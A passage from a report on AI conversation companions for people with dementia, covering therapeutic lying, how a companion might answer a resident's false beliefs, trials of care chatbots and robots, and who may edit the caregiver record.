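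James and colleagues also drew up guidelines. *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* (2006) recommends that homes document when staff should not lie, for each resident if necessary, and train staff in alternatives. Of the 29 psychiatrists in Culley and colleagues' study, only 15 thought the guidelines they were asked about gave an ethical guide to practice, although 21 thought the guidelines could improve communication.

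People with dementia have had less say in whether lying to them is acceptable, but Day, James and colleagues (2011) interviewed some of them for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, then returned for second interviews to develop the findings. The participants accepted lies told in the person's best interests, but it mattered whether the person would be aware of the lie and why the carer was telling it. *Therapeutic lying and approaches to dementia care in Ireland*, from the Institute of Public Health in Ireland, reports that existing codes of practice said lying to patients was never acceptable, yet professionals, unpaid carers and people with dementia all accepted it in certain circumstances.

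All these people were judging lies by human carers. Someone who would forgive her daughter for a kind lie might feel differently about one from a device, especially if its maker earns more when she talks to it longer.

### Whether a companion should go along with a false belief

The usual argument for going along with what the person believes is that telling them the truth each time they ask seems cruel. A woman might learn that her husband has died, grieve as if for the first time, forget, and ask about him again the next day. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for mum* advises that stepping into the person's reality for a while is sometimes the kindest thing to do.

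Hughes, who practised as an old-age psychiatrist, writes that in 25 years he can't remember a case in which carers had to keep up such avoidance or lies as a long-term policy. He describes three bereaved people who were told the truth. One man's sons insisted that nobody tell him his wife had died, and he became so agitated and violent that he needed medication. When a member of staff told him, he was very upset, but the agitation went, he came off the medication, and he attended a small memorial. A woman with advanced dementia took the news calmly and afterwards ignored any mention of her husband. Another woman, who had lost her husband and her son, was distraught each time she heard about the deaths. This became easier over several years, and eventually she recalled both deaths without help.

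All three cases come from one doctor's memory, and he already leaned towards honesty. The third woman also went through many painful conversations first. The deaths were recent, whereas Alan died years ago and Edith has presumably grieved for him once. The cases do show that withholding the truth can itself cause distress, a point missing from the usual argument.

Respect for the person counts against lying, but philosophers have disagreed about how far. Hughes quotes Kant, who allowed no exceptions, and Grotius, who thought that lying to people who couldn't judge for themselves did not wrong them. Grotius's exception fits dementia badly, because the ability to judge declines gradually and varies from one subject to another. Edith may be wrong about Alan and still be able to decide that she doesn't want people humouring her.

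Hughes himself proposes that in an emergency, when everything else has failed, a carer may "conform to the reality" of the person with dementia. Saying "He'll be here tomorrow" is then an act of reassurance, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than merely describing one. One objection is that Edith will still expect Alan tomorrow, whatever the carer meant. Hughes partly accepts this. He calls such a reply excusable but regrettable, and thinks that it should come from compassion and practical wisdom and that the carer should feel uneasy about it.

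This defence is hard to extend to a companion. A designer who writes a rule to go along with false beliefs does so months in advance, for every user and every evening, and nobody is in the room to judge whether a particular evening is an emergency. The exception Hughes allows then becomes normal practice. The maker of a product called KindredMind has adopted a policy of never correcting the user, which has this difficulty. Hughes explicitly rejects a similar method for human carers, SPECAL, under which nobody ever contradicts the person.

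On some days Edith remembers that Alan has died. Kirtley and Williamson mention a woman who sometimes lived in her past, when the truth distressed her further. At other times she shared her carer's sense of the present and could talk about the truth openly. If the companion tells Edith on Monday that Alan will be home at six, and on Tuesday she remembers his funeral, she may stop believing what it tells her about other things, such as lunch. People with paranoid beliefs are at particular risk because they are often looking for evidence that others are lying to them.

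The panel also heard evidence that an untruth can help. A woman accused her daughter of taking her shoes, and the daughter found that when she gave them back and apologised, her mother relaxed and forgave her. Defending herself would have started an argument. The untruth repaired the relationship, at least for the moment. But the daughter was accepting blame for something trivial, and she and her mother had a relationship of many years to repair. A companion has no such history with the person and would not have taken anything to apologise for.

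In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), 11 people with dementia tried three devices in a session of about 45 minutes. Between 50% and 65% of these people and 11 caregivers agreed that they trusted the device's suggestions, depending on the device. Participants (29 in all, including dementia professionals) stressed that robots should avoid emotional deception. One concern was that a person with psychosis might mistake the robot's voice for a hallucination or believe that it belonged to a real person. A companion could therefore cause a false belief even when no one has asked it to go along with one.

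### What a carer can see and a companion often cannot

Telling the truth and lying, the two ends of the inquiry's scale, both depend on somebody being there. When staff told Nora the truth, they took her to her own room, went through photographs of John's life, told her about the beautiful funeral she had attended, and stayed while she grieved. She also felt some relief, because she no longer had to search for him. A smart speaker can say the same words but can't stay with her in any useful sense. A good carer who lies has usually watched the person's face first, tried something gentler, and seen it fail. A companion may get only a flawed transcript of what Edith said. The camera stills in the Speaking Memories system help a little, but they don't show what happened before the session or who else is in the house.

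Language models also seem unreliable at judging when to stop. *ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 149 questions based on an American programme for dementia caregivers. GPT-5.2 did best, with 144 correct. One question was about what to do if a person with dementia breaks eye contact during a conversation. The recommended answer was to pause and try again in a few minutes, as the person may be tired or overloaded, but 79% of the models chose to move back into the person's line of sight. A companion with the same tendency would keep asking Edith about the wedding after she had turned away.

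The questions were all true-or-false or multiple-choice, and each stood alone. A high score on *ADRD-Bench* therefore shows that a model can recognise standard advice, but not what it would say when Edith asks for Alan a third time. The two questions the paper examines in detail don't involve a false belief. Newer models may well do better on the eye-contact question, but assessing how they would handle the conversation with Edith would require a different test.

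All this suggests that a companion should stay near the middle of the scale. It shouldn't announce a death nobody has asked about, and it shouldn't say anything the record shows to be false. It can ask, listen, change the subject, and fetch someone.

### "When will Alan be home?"

The table compares some replies that the companion might give Edith.

| Reply | Approach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
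| "Alan died in 2019, Edith." | Whole truth | She may hear it as new, with nobody beside her |
| "You're thinking about Alan. How did you two meet?" | Validation | She may feel that the companion has dodged the question |
| "Shall we listen to some music?" | Redirection | She may still be worried and ask again |
| "Not this evening, I'm afraid." | Withholding the truth | She may expect him tomorrow |
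| "He'll be home at six." | Lie | She may wait up or go out to look for him |

The second reply is the best one to start with because it is true whether or not Edith remembers that Alan is dead. Its wording needs care, though. In the inquiry's version, the carer says that John "seems like such a wonderful man", and the present tense suggests that he is alive. "Not this evening" is close to a phrase that Hughes offers as a way to avoid a blatant lie. The reply is true, but it works only if Edith draws a false conclusion, so it is closer to the lie than it first appears.

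If Edith keeps asking, the companion can try to find out why. When someone anxiously asks for her dead mother, Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking whether she wants to tell her mother something or is worried about something. Edith might answer that she doesn't like being alone after dark, or that Alan always locks the back door, and a caregiver could act on either answer.

She may also ask, "Is Alan dead?" By then she half knows, and an evasive answer could frighten her more. Unless her family and staff have agreed on something else, the companion should tell her briefly and kindly that he has died, and contact someone who can be with her. It should tell her only if a caregiver has confirmed the record of his death, because reporting a death by mistake would be one of the worst errors it could make.

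An agreed plan is much better than a rule that the software applies to everyone. The panel wanted relatives and staff to respond consistently and to write down what works. It also recommended asking people early in their dementia how they feel about truth-telling later on. The record could have an entry for this, such as "If she asks for Alan, ask about the dance where they met; if she asks whether he has died, tell her and ring Ruth." Because wishes change, this entry needs review like any other. The plan needs review too, and a person has to judge whether to try the truth again. The panel thought it worth trying if it caused only mild confusion last time, but if it made matters considerably worse, carers should wait some time before trying again.

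The companion should tell Ruth or the staff the first time Edith asks for Alan, and afterwards report any pattern, such as the question coming at five every evening. If Edith is very distressed or is putting her coat on to go and find him, the companion should alert somebody at once.

### "I nursed in Bradford"

E5 records Leeds, but Mark wrote it from what he had heard. Nobody knows that Edith is wrong, so a companion that talks with her about Bradford isn't going along with a false belief. Kirtley and Williamson warn against assuming that something is untrue merely because a person with dementia has said it. Language models may make the same mistake. In *ADRD-Bench*, 85% of the models accepted the statement that "the Alzheimer's patient" is unable to perform basic daily activities, although many people in the early stages can. The statement could refer to one particular patient, but a model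 that readily generalises from a diagnosis could also discount what Edith says about her own life.

The worst reply would be to tell Edith she worked in Leeds. That might replace a true memory with Mark's mistake, and it would turn a pleasant chat into a test. The companion could ask, "Mark has written down Leeds; was that another job?" This is honest and could settle the matter, since she may have worked in both cities, but it asks her to account for a discrepancy, which some users would find upsetting. Asking "What were the other nurses like?" doesn't depend on either city. The companion can also say "in Bradford" when Edith has just said it, provided it doesn't add a hospital or street she never mentioned.

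If she asks the companion directly where she nursed, it should give both versions and say who each came from: "You've told me Bradford, and Mark thought it was Leeds." Choosing one would hide that nobody has checked which is right.

Nothing here is urgent. The companion should leave E5 as it is and send Mark or Ruth a note with Edith's exact words and the date, so that one of them can check. It should not keep raising the subject with Edith to collect more evidence.

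### "Nobody has visited me"

This one is harder because the same sentence could have three explanations. Ruth may have come this morning and Edith has forgotten. Ruth may now come on Thursdays, and Edith waited on Tuesday because of E2. Or Ruth may have stopped coming without anyone noticing.

The record doesn't show which is true. E2 states when Ruth is supposed to visit, and it would read the same if she hadn't come for a month. "But Ruth comes every Tuesday" is therefore a bad reply even when it is right. If Edith is being neglected, the companion has contradicted the only person who reported it. "She'll be here soon" is just as bad, because it makes a promise on Ruth's behalf.

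A visitors' book or a care note from this morning is much stronger evidence. If staff have recorded the visit, the companion could say, "The staff wrote that Ruth was here this morning. Are you missing her?" Edith may be pleased to hear it. If she insists that it isn't true, there is no point in arguing, because she can be lonely in the afternoon whether or not Ruth visited that morning. Without such evidence, the companion might say, "That sounds lonely. Shall I let Ruth know that you'd like to see her?" It should offer this only if it can send the message, and should then send it.

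The companion should send a caregiver Edith's words, the date of E2, and the date of the last recorded visit. The caregiver should find out when somebody last saw her and correct E2 if it is out of date. If no one can confirm a recent visit, a person should go and check on her. If Edith says that nobody has brought her food or helped her to the toilet, the check should happen the same day, and the companion should alert someone other than the caregiver who was meant to be helping.

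The companion should keep reporting Edith's claim that nobody visits, even though she makes it often. It could combine ten remarks from one afternoon into a single message so that staff don't get too many alerts. But a setting that stopped the reports after the tenth remark would also stop them if the claim became true.

### Abuse, pain and new medicines

For some statements, the companion should not use the record to judge whether the user is right. Suppose Edith says that a carer hit her last night, and the record describes the same carer as kind and a favourite of hers. Even if the entry is sincere, it is not evidence about what happened last night, and the carer may have written it.

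One witness told the inquiry that her mother had phoned in great distress, said that her husband had abused her, and begged to be taken somewhere safe. The daughter, who didn't yet know that her mother had dementia, thought it over, phoned her father, and concluded that her mother was unwell and needed a doctor. No evidence of abuse emerged. A companion can't do what the daughter did, because she knew both parents, and even her check relied partly on asking the man her mother had accused. The companion should report an allegation to someone not involved in it, such as a safeguarding lead (the member of staff responsible for protecting residents from abuse), in the user's own words and without judging whether it is true.

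An account can also be wrong in its details and still reflect something real. Kirtley and Williamson describe a woman with a leg ulcer who believed that men in her loft were putting worms in her veins. Workmen had once spent a long time repairing her ceiling after a flood. When she was coping well with the ulcer, she thought the men were there to help, and when she wasn't, she thought they were causing her disease. A companion that reassured her that the loft was empty would have missed her difficulty with the ulcer. A person who shouts that a carer is hurting her when the carer has only opened the door may have chronic pain or be dehydrated. A companion would miss these problems whether it corrected the belief or went along with it.

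The record also won't include a drug reaction that began today. The only allergy listed in Edith's care plan is penicillin (E4), but if she says that her new tablets make her itch, she may have another allergy that nobody has written down. The companion should tell a nurse or pharmacist promptly, and call for emergency help if she mentions trouble breathing or a swollen face or tongue. It should not tell her that the tablets are safe, or advise her to stop taking them.

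A new false belief can be a symptom of delirium, a state of confusion that infections and reactions to medicines can cause. The unusual beliefs go away once someone treats the cause. If Edith has never asked when Alan is coming home, then asks six times the day after a prescription change, gently asking her how she and Alan met may be a good reply, but a nurse should hear about her repeated questions that day.

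## Trials with older adults, people with dementia and their families

The advice on how to answer Edith comes from people who have cared for someone with dementia. Learning how users respond to a machine requires trials, but few researchers have tested a companion that draws on a record from caregivers. The closest example is the trial of Speaking Memories, the robot that talks with people about their own photographs.

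### Speaking Memories in senior centres and memory care

Zhao and colleagues tested the system in three stages. Two dementia-care experts and some older adults at a senior centre tried an early version and commented on it. Healthy older adults at another centre then completed full sessions to check that the system ran reliably. Finally, 11 people with dementia used it in assisted living and memory care. The last two stages took place between July and September 2025.

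Each participant had one session of 5 to 30 minutes. Beforehand, the participant or a caregiver put photographs and short notes on the 6Ms into the MemoryLane portal, and the software copied them to a computer on site. In the session, the participant sat in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot, chose a photograph on a tablet, pressed a button and talked about it. A researcher and a caregiver stayed in the room but helped only with technical or practical problems.

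This procedure avoided most of the problems of an older record. Somebody supplied the notes just before the session, so they had little time to go out of date, and the participant may have written some of them. The conversation was about a photograph the participant had just chosen, so nobody had a particular reason to ask when a daughter was coming or what was for lunch, although the profile had headings for mealtimes and medicines.

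GPT-4o had the profile in its prompt at every turn, and each reply went through a guard layer meant to block anything unsafe or too hard to follow. Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking replies against the profile. If GPT-4o got a grandson's name wrong, the robot would probably have said the wrong name.

Participants needed their own photographs, music or videos and a primary caregiver who was willing to take part, so a curated record was fairly easy to make for them. Zhao and colleagues also excluded people with types of dementia other than Alzheimer's disease, dementia beyond the mild stage, or severe difficulties in behaviour or communication. A resident with unlabelled photographs and no visitors could not have joined, so the trial provides no evidence about what a companion would say to someone with an almost empty record.

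### How many people took part

The participant numbers in the paper don't agree with one another.

| Part of the paper | Healthy older adults | People with dementia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Start of the results | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| After exclusions | 1 | 11 | 12 |

Zhao and colleagues left out five healthy people because their signed consent forms were missing. If 17 people took part, that leaves 12, but the results number the participants from P01 to P16, which would leave 11.

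The paper's averages also don't match its table. It reports means of 16.81 exchanges and 17.94 minutes per session, but the 12 people in the table average 16.33 exchanges and 18.5 minutes. The reported means fit whole-number totals for 16 people (269 exchanges and 287 minutes), so they probably include some people whom the paper excludes elsewhere. Other results for the healthy participants' version of the robot could have the same error. The number of people with dementia, however, is the same throughout the paper.

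### Relevant replies and true replies

Two raters judged each of the robot's replies for coherence, meaning whether it was relevant to what the person had just said and to the conversation so far. They rated 88.30% of replies coherent when Pepper used its own hardware, and 92.28% when the team added an external computer, microphone, speaker and camera. At those rates, a session of average length would contain one or two irrelevant replies. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both versions, so the difference may come from clearer sound reaching the speech recognition software. It may also come from the participants, since six people with dementia used the robot without the added equipment and five others used it with the equipment.

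A coherent reply can still be false. The raters compared replies with the conversation, not with the profile or the person's life, so they would have caught a false statement only if it contradicted something already said. If Edith picked a photograph of Ruth and said she was looking forward to seeing her, the raters would have accepted "How lovely that she comes on Tuesdays", although Ruth now comes on Thursdays. They would probably also have accepted a reply that mentioned an invented hospital in a chat about nursing.

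One item on the caregivers' questionnaire came closer to measuring use of the record. It asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the dialogue reflected the person's background or memories. Zhao and colleagues averaged the answers with those to two other items, on whether the robot spoke naturally and whether it adapted to the person's mood, and published only the combined score for the naturalness of the dialogue. At 3.5, it was the lowest of the caregivers' five scores. The personal content could have averaged 4.5 and the other two items 3 each, or the personal content 1.5 and the others 4.5 each. Even a separate score would show only that the robot talked about the person's past, not whether it got the details right, such as the city where Edith worked as a nurse.

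GPT-4o also rated the participants' side of the conversation. One of its scales, from 0 to 3, measured how much personal history each remark contained. The average was 0.81, and individuals ranged from 0 to 1.58. A detailed false memory scores as highly as a detailed true one, so if Edith told a long story about Alan coming home late last night, her score would go up.

Participants rated the robot 4.7 out of 5 for attractiveness and 4.5 for the quality of the interaction, and many said that seeing familiar pictures made the conversation meaningful. Caregivers gave it 4.5 for whether they would recommend it, and some noticed that residents joined in more readily when the robot mentioned particular relatives. That is a good reason to give a companion the names of relatives and to make sure they are correct. But the trial can't show how much the record contributed, because every participant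 had a profile and there was no comparison group that talked to the same robot about the same photographs without one.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's replies sometimes lacked personal grounding, but they don't report how often. Checking each reply against the profile before the robot speaks might help, but the person would wait longer. The pause after the person stopped talking already averaged 9.25 seconds with the plain robot and 5.89 seconds with the extended one, and GPT-4o took about four and a half seconds of that in both versions. Zhao and colleagues warn that long pauses can interrupt recall or make people anxious.

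### Three months of summaries about one woman

The people in the Speaking Memories trial may not have been able to tell when the robot got a fact wrong. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied statements about an older woman with no reported memory problems, who could read and dispute them. Their system uses a language model to turn sensor data into a daily summary for a relative who lives elsewhere. It is not a companion, because nobody talks to it, and no relative wrote its record. The study is still useful here because it follows the model's mistakes about one person's life, and her reactions to them, over three months.

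The researchers first interviewed 12 relatives and two older adults and showed them sample summaries based on a stranger's data. Neither older adult objected to sharing such information with family. They then recruited one mother and her son. The mother, 81 and healthy, lived alone with her dog in an independent living community. Her son, 51, lived about 20 minutes away and phoned once a week. She wore a watch that tracked her heart rate and movement, and 33 sensors around her apartment detected motion, the opening of doors and drawers, and the use of appliances such as the microwave.

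Each morning she had about an hour to read the summary, which GPT-4o mini had written, and remove any sentences she didn't want her son to see. The software then sent it to him whether or not she had looked at it. She opened the summary on 86 of the 90 days that had one, and he opened it on 81.

At the first interview she complained that the summaries were inaccurate. When the researchers went through several days with her, she could confirm only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep after waking at 5:30. She objected mainly that the summaries made her look as if she did "absolutely nothing". The kitchen was full of sensors but there were none outdoors, so the model described her preparing breakfast and left out her walks with the dog. A curated record can misrepresent someone's life in the same way. If Mark writes ten entries about nursing and nobody mentions that Edith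 sang in a choir for 30 years, a companion will keep bringing the conversation back to nursing.

To fill the gaps, the researchers gave the model the community's activities calendar and then more detail about her usual day, and told it to match her routine to the sensor readings. After that, it worked more like a companion with a record of her routine.

One Monday in July, the summary included a nap at a time when she had been at the doctor's and a yoga class that was on the calendar but that she had not attended. Li and colleagues think the sensors picked up some movement around her usual nap time and that the model, which had her routine in its prompt, misidentified this as a nap.

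The model made both mistakes by treating a habit and a timetable as evidence of what had happened that day. The entries were up to date, since she did usually nap in the early afternoon and the class was on the calendar. A companion could make the same mistake with E2 even in the months when Ruth did come on Tuesdays. If Edith asked one Tuesday evening whether anybody had visited, it might say that Ruth had, even if Ruth had stayed at home with a cold. Reviewing the record more often would not prevent this. The software has to store what usually happens separately from what somebody saw happen, and make the difference clear in the prompt.

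A human check did not prevent the mistake either. Researchers read every summary for the first 80 days and could hold back any with clear errors. They let the summary mentioning the nap through, presumably because a nap was plausible and they didn't know about the appointment. A care-home manager who approved a companion's messages without having been on the floor that day would be in the same position.

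Afterwards, the team changed the instructions. If the sensor data supported a routine activity, the model had to report it and cite the evidence. If the data were unclear, it had to express some doubt. If the data were missing or contradicted the activity, it still had to mention the activity but explain the problem. A few days later she wrote that the activity data seemed more accurate, although nobody measured the change. The rule suits a son who reads a summary, but Edith might find "Ruth usually comes on Tuesdays, but nobody has noted a visit today" harder to follow and start to worry that something has happened to Ruth.

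### How she responded to the mistakes

In the first weeks, she enjoyed looking for mistakes, which was partly why she opened the summary every morning. As the summaries improved, she expected more of them. Once they included one walk with the dog, she wanted them to include all three.

By July she had come to think of the summaries as something for her son, and the mistakes began to annoy her. She messaged him through the system that she had not napped and didn't have yoga on Mondays, and suggested that the summary just say "mom woke up the a.m. Alive!" In the interview that followed, she told the researchers, "I guess I just need to accept the inaccuracies." She said that they didn't really affect her and that she didn't know why they bothered her. From then on she routinely reported mistakes to her son or the researchers.

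Her son was much less concerned. He took the line about being alive as a joke and the rest of the message as feedback on the system. He had said early on that he cared about knowing that she was up and about and had not fallen, and a wrongly reported nap makes no difference to that.

Her edits were a poor guide to which sentences were wrong. She deleted ten sentences in three months, all on three days. One described a rise in her heart rate, and she seems to have deleted it so that her son wouldn't worry, not because it was false. On another day the summary listed her as awake at 4 a.m. She told the researchers that the sensors had probably picked up her dog, which was frightened by a storm, but she left the sentence in and didn't mention it to her son. Anyone who used her deletions to measure accuracy would have counted the heart-rate sentence as a mistake and missed the probable error about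 4 a.m. The makers of a companion would have the same problem if they assumed that every entry a caregiver left unchanged was correct.

One pair can't show how common such mistakes are, and Li and colleagues did not set out to measure accuracy. They relied on the mother's own reports and on researchers' checks. They also chose a family in which they expected little tension. They note that more would be at stake if the older person had dementia. The mother knew where she had been on Monday afternoon, but Edith might believe a companion that told her she had slept after lunch.

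### A memoir chatbot with verified entries

In the Speaking Memories trial, whatever a caregiver or participant uploaded went into the profile. *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing* (Meng, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that stores a life event only after a caregiver has verified it. The chatbot helps people with cognitive impairment to tell their life stories. Researchers hold interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, and relatives or caregivers fill in a questionnaire. The chatbot, which uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then asks questions about the verified events and writes passages based on them.

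The database also labels the text of the finished memoir by source, separating the person's own words from the software's paraphrases and from passages the software wrote using verified events. A family could use these labels to see which sentences the person never said.

Twenty people in China aged 67 to 80 were paired by similar cognitive scores, education and storytelling ability. One member of each pair told a story with the chatbot's help for ten minutes. The other had the same time and number of prompts, but no personalised content. The researchers assigned people to balance the two groups, not at random. Psychiatrists who didn't know who had used the chatbot rated the stories out of 5. Scores rose by 0.175 points in the chatbot group and fell by 0.05 in the other. Mood also improved in the chatbot group but hardly changed in the other.

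Meng and colleagues removed everything the software had written before the psychiatrists gave their main ratings. This was a fair way to judge the participants' own storytelling, but it also removed every sentence in which GPT-3.5 could have got a fact wrong. An appendix has ratings with the software's text left in, but these also measure quality rather than accuracy. The psychiatrists scored coherence, richness of detail and how personal the story was, so a detailed false memory could have scored higher than an accurate one with less detail.

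The trial doesn't show what the caregivers' verification achieved either, because everyone who used the chatbot had verified events, and the comparison group had neither the events nor the software's text. Most users felt that the story was still their own. One said that some details felt "a bit off", and a few wanted to check or change the software's wording. These comments may have been about style. Nobody checked the facts in the passages with a relative.

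Two features would need more testing before a companion could copy them. The software is meant to add events that the user mentions but skip any whose cosine similarity to a stored event is at least 0.8. "She nursed in Leeds" and "She nursed in Bradford" are so similar that it might discard Edith's version as a repeat of Mark's, and nobody would hear about the record conflict. One ten-minute session could not show whether this happens. The researchers also protected privacy by sending GPT-3.5 only anonymised descriptions of events. That may be enough for a memoir, but a companion has to be able to say "Ruth", so its software would need to put the names back before it spoke.

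### Longer trials at home

Entries in these records go out of date over months, so a trial has to last long enough for that to happen. *Remindful* (2026) describes a reminder system on iPads in the homes of two people with dementia, for four weeks in one home and eight in the other. In the home with the four-week trial, where a granddaughter was the caregiver, the system delivered 144 reminders. The researchers logged reminders and acknowledgements, and asked caregivers about trust, burden and usefulness. The log shows whether somebody responded to a reminder, but not whether the reminder was still correct, for example if a hairdresser had moved an appointment.

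*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. The robot counted the days since its first activation but did not rely on a record from caregivers. When the researchers replaced one woman's robot with an identical-looking one, the count restarted, which confused her. A technician who replaced a companion that did rely on such a record, without transferring the record, would lose far more information than a day count.

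### False statements that nobody has counted

Speaking Memories, the family summaries and the memoir chatbot all produced statements about real people's lives, but none of the three studies reports what share of them was false.

The Speaking Memories system saved the transcripts and the caregivers' material, so a researcher and a relative could still check together whether each factual statement agrees with the record and whether it is true. They would have 196 exchanges to go through, from the 12 sessions in the paper's table. The table in this report shows both checks applied to some replies that Edith might hear.

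| Reply | Agrees with the record | True | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lunch is at twelve." | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| "Ruth comes on Tuesdays." | Yes | No | The entry |
| "Lunch is at one." | No | No | The search and the model |
| "You nursed in Bradford." | No | Perhaps | The entry, with Mark or an old colleague |

Checking only against the record would miss the mistake about Ruth. Li and colleagues had a similar experience. Before their interviews, a researcher compared four days of sample summaries with the sensor data and found no incorrect facts. Later, in the three-month study, the woman herself had to point out the nap, because the sensors had no information about her doctor's appointment.

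The 196 exchanges would be enough to find a common problem but not to rule out a rare one. If the checkers found no false statements in a sample, a rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of replies checked

The limit for 196 replies is about 1.5%. A companion that answered Edith 50 times a day could still tell her something false about her own life roughly five times a week. To lower the limit to one reply in a thousand, the checkers would need 3,000 replies without a mistake. They would need even more in practice, because the rule only holds if replies are independent, but a companion with one wrong entry will repeat it.

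The three studies also provide little evidence about whether people with dementia notice, believe or act on false statements, or how they react to being corrected. In a sample conversation from *A Goal-Oriented Chatbot for Engaging the Elderly Through Family Photo Conversations*, an older person says when a photograph was taken, and the chatbot replies that they "might be mistaken". Some people would laugh at that, but others might stop talking.

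Researchers can put false entries into a simulated patient's record, but it would be hard to justify telling a person with dementia something untrue to watch their reaction. They would have to wait for errors to appear in the record without intervention, while a caregiver checked it every week or two and noted what the companion had said since the last check. That would take months in people's homes, but the trial of Speaking Memories gave each person half an hour at most.

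## Who may write and correct the record

Somebody has to be able to change E2 when Ruth moves her visits to Thursday, but if everyone with a login can change everything, any of them can also delete the record of Edith's penicillin allergy. AI-Care, the assistant that Yadav and colleagues designed, addresses this by locking part of the record.

### A locked store and an open one

AI-Care runs on top of Interactive-Care, a website where people with dementia and relatives who live elsewhere share a calendar, to-do lists and messages. AI-Care keeps its information in two stores. Only caregivers can change the first, which holds medications, allergies and other information that could lead to injury if wrong. The second holds calendar entries, to-do items and half-finished requests, and the user can change it by talking to the assistant.

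Suppose Edith asks AI-Care to put Ruth's visit in her calendar. The software classifies the request and checks that it is permitted. Fixed program code then collects the details. If she hasn't given a time, it prompts her for one. If two existing entries match, it offers a numbered list, and if she names a different day from the one she confirmed earlier, it flags the conflict. The software runs a final check just before it changes the database. These checks can also block a to-do item that conflicts with a known allergy.

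The software also checks that the caregiver and the user have a valid link. It takes their identities from the server, not from the conversation, so a misheard name shouldn't send Edith's appointment to another user's calendar. It logs changes and every refusal on safety grounds, and caregivers can use the log to review what the assistant has done.

Four women with mild to moderate disease, aged 84 on average, tried the AI-Care assistant after using Interactive-Care for four weeks. They used it to add a to-do item, add a calendar entry and check their allergy list. They rated the assistant 4 for trustworthiness and 4.5 for competence on scales from 1 to 5, and all four wanted it included in Interactive-Care.

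Yadav and colleagues report a mean competence score of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.41, which must be a mistake, because four ratings with that mean and a maximum of 5 can't have a standard deviation above 1. If 4.5 is the median, the only whole-number ratings that fit are 5, 5, 4 and 2, which would mean one of the four women found the assistant rather incompetent.

The pilot did not test what happens when an entry in the record is wrong. A participant who read out an incorrect allergy list would still have completed the task.

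The lock keeps E4, the penicillin allergy, in place however often Edith denies it. But if the nurse meant to record a different antibiotic, the lock also preserves that mistake, and Edith may be the only person who remembers which tablets gave her a rash. Yadav and colleagues mention procedures for caregivers to update the locked store, but don't describe any way for the user to start an update. Edith needs a way to dispute the entry, one that sends her words to a nurse and leaves the allergy in force. A related feature of *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a design for chatbot memory, flags health facts for reconfirmation when they don't fit the established pattern.

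E5 suits neither of AI-Care's stores. In the locked store, Mark's second-hand "Leeds" would be as hard to change as a recorded allergy. In the open one, Edith could replace it with Bradford, which may well be right, but on a bad evening she could also replace it with something that never happened. *Fortunate Recall* offers an approach that would suit E5 better, which is to keep both versions and note the ambiguity when confidence that a new fact replaces an old one is low.

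### How edits go wrong

A valid link between caregiver and user shows only that somebody once approved it. Suppose a care home has two residents called Edith, and a nurse with both pages open records one's penicillin allergy on the other's page. The allergic resident's record is then missing a warning she needs, and the false entry remains on the other's. AI-Care's check would allow the edit because the nurse is validly linked to both residents. Showing the resident's photograph and date of birth beside the save button would probably prevent more of these mistakes than the link check does.

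*AIM* (2026), a memory framework for systems with many users, assigns private facts such as medical information to one user and makes general knowledge visible to everyone. In a care home, the time of lunch could be a shared entry, which staff would need to correct only once. But if the software wrongly classed a resident's diagnosis as shared, every other resident's companion could mention it.

People may also keep access to the record after they should have lost it. A care assistant who leaves in March may still be able to edit it in June because nobody removed her account. Staff access can be set to end with the contract, but there is no equivalent date for relatives, so an estranged son may keep his access until somebody remembers to remove it.

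*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes a design that deals with some of these errors. The software can propose a change to consent, authorised contacts or the care plan, but only an authenticated amendment that a person has approved takes effect. For riskier actions, each approval records who gave it, their role, what it covers and when it expires. A caregiver's report can start a review but can't change anyone's permissions. Text in a care note can't change them either, so a line such as "Mark may now see everything" would not give Mark access.

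The design also numbers each version of the record, which prevents relatives from accidentally overwriting each other's changes. Suppose Ruth and Mark both open version 12. Ruth changes the visiting day from Tuesday to Thursday and saves version 13. Mark, whose screen still shows Tuesday, adds a story about nursing and saves. His save would change the day back to Tuesday, but the version number shows that he started from an old version, so the software rejects his edit or merges it with Ruth's.

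Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 simulated cases, including a withdrawn consent, a mismatched identity and two out-of-date edits. It handled all 18 correctly, while two simpler systems handled only two and one. This is hardly surprising, because the simpler systems lacked most of the features the cases were written to test. The tests with parts of the design removed are more informative. When the researchers removed the version check, the software accepted both out-of-date edits, and when they removed its store of current consent and roles, it allowed contact with a relative after consent had been withdrawn.

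All of this took place in a test program with no real patients or relatives. The cases show whether the software follows an approval, but not whether the approver was right. If Mark reloads the page and deliberately changes Thursday back to Tuesday, the version check won't stop him.

Copying causes a different error. At the end of the month, a busy nurse may paste the old summary into a new form, which gives a year-old visiting day today's date and a new author. Any review date based on the date of writing is then useless. The software should keep the original provenance with copied text and restart the review interval only when someone confirms that entry. Shorter forms might help too. A nursing assistant in *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) recalled an earlier system that had required 50 questions per patient.

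The hardest case is an entry that somebody wrote because it suits them. "Mark's visits upset her" may be a careful observation or one side of a family quarrel. "She likes to be in bed by seven" may describe Edith's preference or what suits the night shift. Checks on links, versions and expiry dates wouldn't stop either entry, because the author is allowed to edit the record and the sentence is plausible. Provenance helps a little by showing who wrote the entry, but a better check is to ask Edith, or somebody who doesn't benefit from the answer.

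### What care workers know and what families decide

Green and colleagues held workshops in 2024 with 24 professional caregivers in the United States. Eighteen were personal health aides, who look after people at home, and six were nursing assistants in care facilities. The workshops were about an imaginary system of sensors in older people's homes, so the caregivers mentioned records only incidentally.

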